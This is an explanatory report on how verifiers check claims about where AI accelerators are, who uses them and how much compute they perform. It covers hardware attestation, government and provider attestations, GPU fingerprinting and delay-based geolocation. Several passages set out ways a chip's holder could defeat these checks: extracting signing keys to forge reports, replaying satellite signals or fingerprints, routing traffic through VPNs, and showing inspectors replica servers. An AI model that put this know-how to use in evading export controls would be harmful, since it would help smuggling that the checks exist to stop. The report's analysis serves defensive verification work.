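# What Counts as Proof of Compute and Location Claims

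## What does a verifier of compute and location claims have to decide?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do AI arithmetic far faster than ordinary processors and are installed by the thousand in data centres. Governments regulate AI partly through compute because it is easier to observe and withhold than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, states can restrict who gets the chips, and arithmetic operations can in principle be counted, as Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. US export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict which chips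 may go to which countries and buyers.

Rules like these depend on facts that officials can't observe from an office. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none set up an independent technical way to check them. Export controls similarly assume that somebody can tell where a chip went after its sale, but they provide no way to find out.

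Officials, customers and companies work with claims, which are statements that still need to be checked, such as "these chips are in Malaysia" or "this model took 10^25 operations to train". A verifier checks the evidence for a claim against a policy on what is acceptable. The evidence often includes an attestation, which is a statement by an identifiable person, organization or device that the claim is true, usually signed.

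### The parts of a claim

A verifier might have to check the claim that "10,000 accelerators stand in a data centre in Johor, run by company X for customer Y". Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, describes Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, as the country's top data-centre hub, in a region where Chinese companies reportedly went to rent computing power because they had been unable to import advanced chips directly since 2022.

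The sentence combines several claims, though it reads like one fact. It gives a number, a place, an operator and a user. It calls the chips only "accelerators", without specifying which chips they are or how powerful they are, and it omits the workload (what the chips are computing), which may be what the verifier most wants to know. Each of these details needs its own evidence.

| Part | What the verifier needs to know | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
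|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which individual chips are these, and are they genuine? | Signed reports from the chips; serial numbers | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| Power | How many operations a second can each chip do? | The maker's specification for that model | How much of that speed anyone uses |
| Number | How many chips are there? | Shipping records, inventory logs, a count on site | Chips missing from the records or kept elsewhere |
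| Place | Where are they now? | Signal timing, inspection | Who controls them |
| Operator | Who runs them? | Leases, company filings | Who rents the computing power |
| User | Who is the customer, and who stands behind it? | Identity checks, contracts, payments | What the customer computes |
| Workload | What are the chips doing? | Usage logs, power draw, signed reports on software | Work on chips outside the logs |

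An error in one part carries over into others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a cloud provider could work out how much compute a customer has had, by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the seconds of activity and the number of chips. If each of the 10,000 accelerators peaks at 10^15 operations a second and the customer gets 40% of that, together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 29 days. If half of the chips don't exist, the same run takes about 58 days. A regulator who wants to know how much training has taken place therefore also needs to know whether the serial numbers belong to real chips.

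The Johor claim has a real counterpart. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. The owner of the site, the operator of the chips and the user are three different parties, so identifying the site's owner would not tell the verifier that Alibaba was the user.

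In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, citing the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to a place or user that the export authorisation does not allow. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that the subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US rules. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters then obtained Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The unusually detailed records include an order worth US$1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, placed under an agreement with the Alibaba subsidiary. But they do not identify the end users of the computing power, and they contain no evidence that hardware reached China or that Chinese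 firms used it remotely. A verifier would also need another document to work out how many accelerators were ordered, because the 440 systems, at about US$3.5 million each, are evidently not single chips.

Which parts of a claim matter depends on the rule. Until recently, a Chinese company could lawfully rent advanced chips in many overseas data centres, so an export officer could concentrate on location and ownership. AsiaOne reports that the November rules require licences for certain overseas data centres that provide significant computing capacity to Chinese firms. Officers therefore need evidence about the user, which had been optional for many sites.

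### Four families of attestation, and inspection

A hardware attestation is a report on a device's identity and software state, signed with a key held inside the device. It is suited to checking the identity part of the claim and can provide some evidence about the workload, but it doesn't show who paid for the machine time.

Location attestation is evidence of where a device is. A server at a known place can time a chip's signed reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The device can also report its own position, or a person can state it. This family overlaps with the others, since a ministry's certificate that the chips are in Johor is also a location attestation.

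A government attestation is a state's certificate, licence or assurance about a site, a user or a shipment. It carries legal authority, but a state can vouch only for what its officials can find out. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026), but since July 2025 it has required one to export or re-export high-performance US chips. Its permit files are therefore better evidence of authorised departures than of what arrived. On 12 November, the trade minister was still considering a law to let the government monitor data-centre operations and chip use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

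The fourth family is the service-provider attestation, a cloud or data-centre operator's statement about its own hardware, sites or customers. The operator often knows more than anyone else about who uses the machines, but it also chooses what to state. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the cloud company Aolani leases servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani stated that it followed all applicable export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. The second claim concerns ownership, so a verifier whose policy concerns users would learn more from the customer's name.

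Physical inspection is older than any of these methods for checking computing hardware, and arms control has long relied on it. An inspector visits the building, counts the machines and reads the serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly, and they note that an inspector needs a record of which chips should be there to confirm that the right ones are present. Inspectors can also look in the wrong places. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on visits to particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

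A verifier can use inspection and electronic evidence for different parts of the task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first locating chips, for instance through self-reports and inspections or by watching the factories, and monitoring them from then on with cameras or on-chip mechanisms.

### Who does what when someone checks evidence

Engineers have a vocabulary for this work that also fits paper evidence. It comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which describes how one computer can decide whether to trust another at a distance. RFC 9334 is an informational document rather than a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards.

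The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence against an appraisal policy and issues a result. A relying party acts on the result, for example by granting access or sending confidential data. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester's device can collect and sign evidence properly. The verifier also needs reference values to compare the evidence with, such as the fingerprint of approved software. One organisation may hold several of these roles. By default in the architecture, the relying party does not believe that the attester complies, so the attester has to prove that it does.

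The same roles apply when the verifier is an export officer instead of a computer. The officer reads an end-user statement, the form in which a buyer declares who will use the chips and for what. The buyer is the attester and the form is the evidence. A company registry that confirms the buyer's existence and directors acts as an endorser, and government blacklists serve as reference values. BIS's published know-your-customer guidance, which lists warning signs, is part of the appraisal policy. The relying party is the licensing authority that approves or refuses the shipment, which may well be the officer's own agency.

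These terms are most useful when people disagree about what a piece of evidence was for. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two models. In the passport model, the attester takes its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows that result to others. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier it chooses. Anyone who accepts a result under the passport model also accepts the verifier's policy, usually without reading it. Malaysia's trade ministry objected to treating its visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied as such a result. According to Tan, the ministry said the visits were routine monitoring and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared".

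Every such arrangement relies on something that nobody checks. Birkholz and colleagues separate trust, a choice that one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party that may justify the choice. A verifier of chip signatures stores the manufacturer's public key and believes whatever is signed with the matching private key. The export officer believes the registry. Each of these is a trust assumption, something the verifier must take as true without checking it for the evidence to prove the claim. More evidence can replace one assumption with another that is easier to accept, but it cannot remove every assumption.

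### Four tests for any piece of evidence

**Who could forge it?** The verifier wants evidence that no one with a motive could forge. A buyer can forge an invoice. A chip's signature is much harder to fake, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's private key as the main security problem for location reports, because anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The possible forgers therefore include anyone who has the chip in a laboratory and anyone who handled its key in the factory.

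**Is it fresh?** Chips move, so a statement that was true in March may be false in June. Computers commonly check freshness with a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the attester must include in its signed reply. The nonce shows that the reply was signed after the verifier asked, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the device may have recorded the values long before it signed them. Auditors can apply the same principle without cryptography. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an auditor on a live video tour give staff a code and ask them to hold it up immediately. They also propose random return requests, under which an owner would have to deliver a chip with a particular serial number to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Neither check covers the following day, so the policy has to set an age at which evidence expires.

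**Is it bound to the right device?** Binding is proof that two pieces of evidence, such as an identity and a signal delay, concern the same device at the same time. Without it, a verifier can mistake true facts about two different machines for facts about one. US prosecutors allege a crude version of this deception in a 2026 indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real equipment had gone illegally to China. The serial numbers could be correct, because the stickers can be attached to any machine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check in which a powered-on chip proves its identity cryptographically, with serial numbers used only as a first screen.

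**What does it leave unproved?** Even genuine, fresh and well-bound evidence can leave part of a claim unproved, most commonly whether there are undeclared chips or workloads. If 10,000 chips in Johor all respond correctly, the verifier knows about those chips but not about another 2,000 that may be in a warehouse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore separates three tasks: confirming declared workloads, ruling out undeclared workloads on known clusters, and searching for undeclared clusters. Signatures from known chips do little for the third task, because a hidden cluster sends no signatures.

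### Why one verifier accepts what another refuses

The results of these tests depend on the verifier, because different verifiers suspect different parties. An export officer mostly worries about the buyer, who may be a front for a blacklisted company. The buyer's statement is therefore weak evidence, but the records of an independent data-centre operator may be good evidence. A hospital that rents computing power to process patient files suspects the operator. The operator's assurance then needs proof itself, and the hospital may prefer a signature from the chip.

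It also matters who holds the device. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone with physical possession can attack a device in ways a remote party cannot, so a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere. They also warn against treating every genuine device as authorised. For example, a company wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same brand. An export officer likewise has reason to ask for more than proof that a chip is a real Nvidia product, since smuggled chips are real Nvidia products too.

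A host state's certificates are much weaker evidence when the state itself is under suspicion, and a stake in the outcome is enough to raise that suspicion. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The government says it will not let others use the country to get round export controls, and it may be sincere, but a foreign agency can still want evidence from someone with less to lose.

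The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia is developing a location check in which its chips exchange messages with servers that Nvidia runs. The check is very useful to a US official who trusts Nvidia and suspects a reseller, but almost useless to a government that suspects Nvidia, or suspects that the US government can give it orders, because Nvidia controls both ends of the measurement.

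A verifier has to consider the suspect's resources as well as its identity. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. He argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, much as nuclear safeguards do, because making it impossible is too high a standard. One method in the survey tells AI training from other computing work by its power use and network traffic patterns, and has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises training as something else. A cloud company can therefore already use it to monitor ordinary customers, but a treaty inspector facing a hostile state would have little reason to accept the result.

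## What does a hardware attestation prove?

The chip's maker supplies the key that signs a hardware attestation, and the machine's operator never sees it. This gives a verifier who can't visit the building evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word. Chip makers designed the method for cloud customers who process confidential data on somebody else's computers, and tracking AI chips is in some ways harder.

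A cloud company usually divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and rents them to different customers. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read everything in their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner by encrypting the program's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. It can also attest to what it is running. Intel's TEE for virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the most common AI accelerators, also have a confidential mode, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that this mode needs an Intel or AMD processor with one of these features. Evidence about a confidential AI server therefore comes from at least two manufacturers.

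### From the factory to the signed report

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe AMD's procedure in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They note that other makers' processors differ mostly in naming and in the details of the firmware, the built-in software that starts first.

During manufacture, AMD burns secret values into fuses on each processor. A small security processor on the same chip derives the signing key from those secrets and the firmware's version numbers. Each chip therefore has its own key, which changes whenever its firmware changes. The calculation cannot be reversed, so someone who learns the key for an old version cannot work out the key for a new one. Nvidia also fuses a key onto each GPU.

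When the machine is switched on, the firmware loads first. An Nvidia GPU uses a check called secure boot to run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The hardware blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset. Secure boot limits what can run, but an outsider also needs a record of what did run, which measurement provides.

Measuring software means hashing it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, and a change to a single byte produces a different number. AMD's security processor builds up the virtual machine's initial memory in small blocks called pages, and after each page it computes a new digest:

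Dₙ = H(Dₙ₋₁, H(contents of page n), address, page type, permissions)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384 and Dₙ₋₁ is the digest after the previous page. Because each digest includes the one before it, the final value depends on every page, its location in memory and the order in which the pages were loaded. In a typical launch, the final value covers the virtual machine's firmware, its operating system kernel with the kernel's settings and start-up files, and the processor's initial state.

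The verifier now sends a fresh nonce. Software inside the virtual machine passes it to the security processor, which reserves 64 bytes for such data. The security processor combines the nonce with the digest, the firmware versions, the chip's identity number and settings such as whether debugging is on, then signs them all. The signed report is about a kilobyte long. The 64 bytes can instead hold a hash of the nonce and an encryption key, which lets a customer tie the report to the connection it will use to send its data.

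At this point the verifier has a signature from a key it has never seen before. AMD links that key to itself with a chain of certificates. Its root key signs a certificate for each processor family's key, and the family key signs one for the individual chip. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one. The verifier must also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. Nvidia runs three online services for the same tasks. One appraises GPU reports, another supplies reference values and the third gives the status of certificates. A customer who uses all three relies on Nvidia as endorser, source of reference values and verifier.

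A valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine hardware. The verifier still has to compare the digest with the one it expects, and set a minimum firmware version so that it doesn't accept a machine with known flaws. Computing the expected digest in advance is difficult because everyone who builds the software must get exactly the same bytes, and even a timestamp in one file can change the digest.

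A GPU can fail the comparison even if nobody has tampered with it. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's diagnostic tools repair faulty memory by permanently switching off the bad channels. Nvidia warns in an advisory that this repair changes the measurements and can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. A customs officer who treated every failed check as a sign of tampering could therefore accuse owners whose chips had only been repaired.

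### Which chips support it

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, including the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full-rack system. Nvidia's release notes name the H100, H200, H20, H800 and B200. Nvidia designed the H20 and H800 for China under earlier export limits, so the feature exists both on chips those limits covered and on chips designed to comply with them. Among CPUs, AMD has offered SEV-SNP since its EPYC 7003 series, and recent generations of Intel's Xeon offer TDX. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure.

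A GPU that supports attestation can produce a signed report only if the operator has switched on its confidential mode and paired it with a suitable processor. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that many gaming and workstation GPUs, which people also rent out for AI work, give the renter no signed report.

### What a valid report leaves open

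Suppose that all 10,000 accelerators in the Johor claim return valid reports from confidential virtual machines. The verifier learns that the chips are genuine, which models they are, which firmware they run and what software the virtual machines started with, but learns nothing about whether the chips are in Johor. AMD's report, for example, has fields for the chip, the firmware, the software and the security settings, but none for location.

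This gap also affects ordinary cloud customers. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding a report to the encrypted connection that carries it. None stopped a relay attack, in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. SC Media attributes the weakness to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than server location. Proposals for locating chips therefore combine the signature with timed pings.

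A hardware attestation also does not prove who owns the chip, because the chip's key stays the same when the server is sold, leased or stolen. An export officer needs another record to connect a chip to its owner, such as a sales register that lists identity numbers.

Attestation reports can establish only a minimum number of chips, because undeclared chips don't appear in them. Even that minimum depends on being able to tell the chips apart. Some cloud providers dislike exposing which physical processor a customer is using, so AMD offers them an alternative signing key whose certificate omits the chip's identity. Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equally good evidence that the hardware is genuine, which is true for a customer who wants to protect data. But reports under the alternative key are nearly useless for counting AMD servers, because a hundred such reports could come from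 one processor.

The digest in a report also describes the virtual machine only at launch. It omits files that the machine opens later, code that it downloads and anything an intruder does after the start. It also omits work done outside the protected virtual machine, whether on the same server or another one. Even for the software it covers, Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies the software without describing its behaviour. If a company attests that it is running a program whose source code it keeps secret, the verifier can confirm that the program is the same one that ran yesterday, but not whether it trains a model or serves one to customers.

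The attestation report also doesn't state how many operations the GPU performed. GPUs have performance counters, which record activity such as arithmetic instructions and memory use, and Ansari describes proposals to adapt those on the H100 for measuring compute. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing. A regulator who wants to measure compute therefore can't use the counters in that mode.

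### What the verifier has to trust

A customer of an ordinary cloud has to trust the hypervisor, the management software and the staff who run both. SEV-SNP removes the need to trust most of them but requires a great deal of trust in AMD. According to Asad and colleagues, the customer must trust that AMD built no back door into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, writes security firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates. Somebody who obtained AMD's signing keys could certify processors that do not exist, and a government that thinks a rival state controls the chipmaker will not assume that the keys are secure.

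The assumption about firmware has already failed. Asad and colleagues describe research from 2026 in which a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors extracted the root secret from which a chip's signing keys derive. An attacker with that secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring a minimum version offers no protection. AMD patched the flaw that allowed initial access, but a patch doesn't change secrets that have already leaked, and revocation helps only if AMD finds out which chips to revoke.

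Attestation is more useful against a flaw that doesn't compromise the keys. Google researchers found that an attacker might load malicious microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, and remove a virtual machine's protection. AMD rated the flaw high severity and issued updates. A confidential virtual machine can use attestation to check that the fix is active, so a customer can refuse to send data to any server without it.

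The remaining assumption is that nobody who holds the chip can extract the key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers recovered attestation keys, which according to SecurityWeek also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another physical attack on Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the 2025 findings, but replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice covering its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, Intel treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. In a fuller statement on the earlier findings, Intel (2025) concedes that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical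 capabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that processor microcode updates cannot fix the memory encryption.

Nvidia's threat model is slightly different. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the confidential mode addresses "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". But the mode relies on the virtual machine that Intel's or AMD's processor protects, so a GPU customer also depends on which attacks those companies' threat models cover.

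A company may fix a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model, but it released fixes in December 2025 and assigned a bit in the attestation report to show whether a machine has them. A verifier can't count on companies to fix such flaws, but it can include this bit in its policy.

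### When the suspect owns the machine

The makers' position is reasonable for the market they had in mind. Asad and colleagues observe that a cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware. SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company may be hostile when running the hypervisor but is honest when housing the hardware. A hospital that rents a virtual machine can often accept that assumption. It fears a dishonest employee, another customer who breaks in, or a court order served on the operator, and it has some reason to think that a large provider won't let anyone take its servers apart.

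An export officer who relies on an attestation has to assume that the chip's owner hasn't extracted its key. That is much less plausible when the owner may be a smuggler who owns the building, holds the chips for years and makes money by moving them. Nobody else is present to notice an opened server. With the extracted key, an ordinary computer at the declared site can answer for a chip that has gone abroad, and its response will have a correct signature, a fresh nonce and an intact certificate chain.

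How much work an attacker must do also depends on the verifier's policy. If the hospital accepts a report from any genuine processor, a key stolen from any one machine could be enough to deceive it. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only named chips at a provider it knows. The officer already expects particular chips, so a smuggler would need a separate key for each chip moved, provided that the maker gives every chip its own. Someone moving thousands of chips would still be deterred if extracting each key took a laboratory a month, but not if extraction became quick and routine. The verifier cannot tell from the reports which is the case.

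Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. It suggests that an owner can show which machines it controls by identifying the platform certificates it holds. This helps a verifier who trusts the owner's building, and some services also ask for evidence that a machine is in a professional data centre. It gives the export officer no new evidence, because the building belongs to the suspect.

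*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers that governance uses need robust anti-tamper protection, possibly strong enough to resist attackers with a state's resources. That is a much higher standard than chip makers have set for themselves. Current hardware attestation is good evidence when the operator is remote or merely careless, but not when the chip's owner has a laboratory, in which case it is weak.

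### Physical fingerprints instead of stored keys

Anyone who copies a chip's stored key can impersonate that chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes instead identifying a GPU by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design, which software can detect. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to web browsers, where websites already use such differences to recognise a visitor's device.

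In Tee and Happel's scheme, every chip runs a test program before it is sold, and the results are stored. Later, a trusted server has the chip run the test again, compares the new results with the stored ones, and checks how long the reply took.

The test makes a GPU's parallel processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it found there, which shows its place in the order. The pattern over many rounds differs from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The server also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. If each chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could record it once, move the chip and keep replaying the recording.

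Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each of two seeds ten times on every chip, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs to register the fingerprint and two as later checks. They matched each new fingerprint to the registered one with the smallest sum of absolute differences. This identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Running the check twice and keeping the better match raised accuracy to 100%, with a lower confidence bound of 98.5%. In another trial with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

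All 24 chips were the same model, which makes the result more impressive, but 24 is a small number. At 98.8% accuracy, checking 10,000 accelerators once each would misidentify about 120 of them, and accuracy would probably fall as the register grew and more chips resembled one another. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip at scale. Every GPU in the accuracy test was already on the register, so the test doesn't show how often the method would mistake an unregistered chip for a registered one. Tee and Happel also haven't yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

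Timing is a harder problem because the response time includes both the signal's journey and the 2.9 seconds of computing. An owner who ran the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in optical fibre to cover an extra 2,900 km in each direction. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster code or overclocking could achieve this. The scheme also fails if someone can simulate a chip quickly enough to answer in its place. Tee and Happel call for repeated attempts to break the method, and suggest keeping several fingerprinting functions in reserve so that an owner who has defeated one can't be sure of defeating the next.

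The scheme relies on a register of each chip's answers, recorded before sale. Anyone who obtained those answers could reply without having the chip, so the verifier must trust whoever runs the tests and guards the results. Each seed can be used only once, so weekly checks over five years would need 260 seeds. At eight registration runs per seed, each chip would need about 100 minutes of testing before sale. Chips already in use have no such record.

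Alpay and Alpay instead consider a customer who rents a GPU without a TEE and suspects the provider of swapping it for another. The customer can run a small program, without special privileges, that measures how many clock cycles each processing unit takes to read from different parts of memory. The program condenses these delays into summary statistics and puts a hash of them into a short "topology certificate", along with hashes of the code and settings. Someone else can check the certificate against the summary without a GPU.

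Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. During six hours at full load, the RTX 5090's table hardly changed, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles per unit. The method also distinguished designs. The H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66, with a penalty of 31 cycles for crossing between them, and the B200's into two groups of 74, with a penalty of 30. The V100 showed no division, so the method could reveal that a provider had billed for a B200 but supplied a V100. They also used timings from public network probes to place the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and the V100 within 270 km.

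Alpay and Alpay's headline figure for identity is 100% accuracy, but it comes from telling apart one RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000. The classifier sorted 358 sets of measurements, one for each processing unit on the two chips. The chips are different products with different numbers of units, so the result doesn't show that the method can separate two cards of the same model. For that, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others. Tee and Happel's results from 24 H200s are more relevant, though they come from a different test.

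Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint also defeats relays, because a stand-in machine can't reproduce the registered chip's table of delays. That holds when the customer runs the measurement and the stand-in is honest hardware. But the table is useful because it stays the same, and the published certificate includes no fresh challenge from the verifier, so an owner who wanted to mislead an export officer could submit an old table. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent this kind of replay. The certificate also doesn't establish that the firmware is intact, and a host can refuse to run the program. Alpay and Alpay accept these limits and recommend the maker's own attestation wherever the chip supports it.

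## What counts as evidence of where a chip is?

A chip can sign an equally valid report in Shenzhen and in Johor, so a verifier needs another signal to locate it. The candidates are satellite positioning, a lookup of the chip's internet address, a location field that the device fills in itself, and the delay before the chip answers a message. Satellite positioning is the most precise, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, whereas delay typically places a device to within 10 to 1,000 km. Most proposals for AI chips still use delay because the chip's holder has much less control over it.

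### Who controls each signal

A satellite receiver calculates its position from radio signals, and whoever holds the receiver can transmit false ones beside it. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easy to imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200. Another team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Satellite signals often can't even get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out.

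Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. An undated follow-up to Brass and Aarne's paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals at data centres near borders, where the owner would have to install an antenna. Authentication would stop an owner from forging a signal, but the owner might still record genuine signals at the declared site and replay them to a chip elsewhere. IAPS raises this risk even for encrypted satellite systems.

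Internet-address lookup uses databases that match addresses to places. The chip's holder can route its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or another intermediary in an approved country. In *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this kind of location check easily spoofed. It can still help as a cross-check when the operator isn't trying to cheat. When Alpay and Alpay timed signals from a rented machine in Sofia, the results fit both Sofia and Reykjavik. The machine's network address settled the question in favour of Sofia because it pointed to a Bulgarian telecoms company.

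A device can also report its own location. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published as RFC 9711, defines a common format for attestation reports that includes a location field. The field must contain latitude and longitude, and may add altitude, accuracy, heading and speed. The device's signature lets the verifier detect changes made to the coordinates in transit, but it doesn't show that they were correct when signed, because the device may have copied them from a GPS receiver that its owner had fed false signals.

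The coordinates may also be old. The IETF allows a device to store a position for minutes, hours or days before creating the report. It provides a separate timestamp or age for the position, which the verifier needs to check as well as the nonce.

A landmark server at a known location measures how long the chip takes to reply. The holder controls the chip and part of the network route, and can use either to delay the reply, but no equipment can make it arrive sooner than light could have carried it.

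| Signal | Typical precision | What the holder controls | How a holder could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 m | The receiver and the signals around it | Transmit or replay signals |
| Internet-address lookup | A city or country, with errors | The route to the internet | Use a VPN or proxy |
| Location field in a signed report | Same as the sensor behind it | The sensor, and possibly the software | Give the device a false position |
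| Measured delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Extra delay, but not the speed of light | Copy the chip's key or take over a landmark |

### How a delay becomes a distance

Suppose that a landmark sends a message to a chip and receives the reply after a round-trip time T. If the straight-line distance between them is d, the message travelled at least d on the way out and at least d on the way back. It cannot have gone faster than light in a vacuum, c. Detours, queues in the network and the chip's own processing only add time. Therefore

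T ≥ 2d / c, which gives d ≤ c × T / 2

Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km between the landmark and the chip. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 100 km. The calculation uses only the landmark's clock. If the chip instead sent a single message stamped with its own time, the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock as well.

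If a landmark in Singapore measures a 5 ms round trip to a chip, the chip is within 5 × 150 = 750 km, because a signal travels at most 300 km per ms and has to go there and back. Hainan, China's southern island province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 4,000 / 300 = 13.3 ms, or 20 ms through fibre. The 5 ms reply therefore cannot have come from Hainan or the Chinese mainland beyond it, whatever equipment the holder has.

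The 750 km circle from the same reading includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the chip could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore itself. The reading gives an export officer very good evidence that the chip isn't in China, but not that it is in Johor, because the strait between Johor and Singapore is only about a kilometre wide at its narrowest. Light crosses it and returns in less than a hundredth of a millisecond, far less than the ordinary variation in network delays.

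Using the fibre speed gives a smaller circle, but it assumes that the holder has no faster connection, and radio or satellite laser links could be faster. IAPS uses the fibre speed in its main example, in which a company installs a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Typical traffic between the two cities takes 4.665 ms each way, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km, so the verifier can no longer exclude China.

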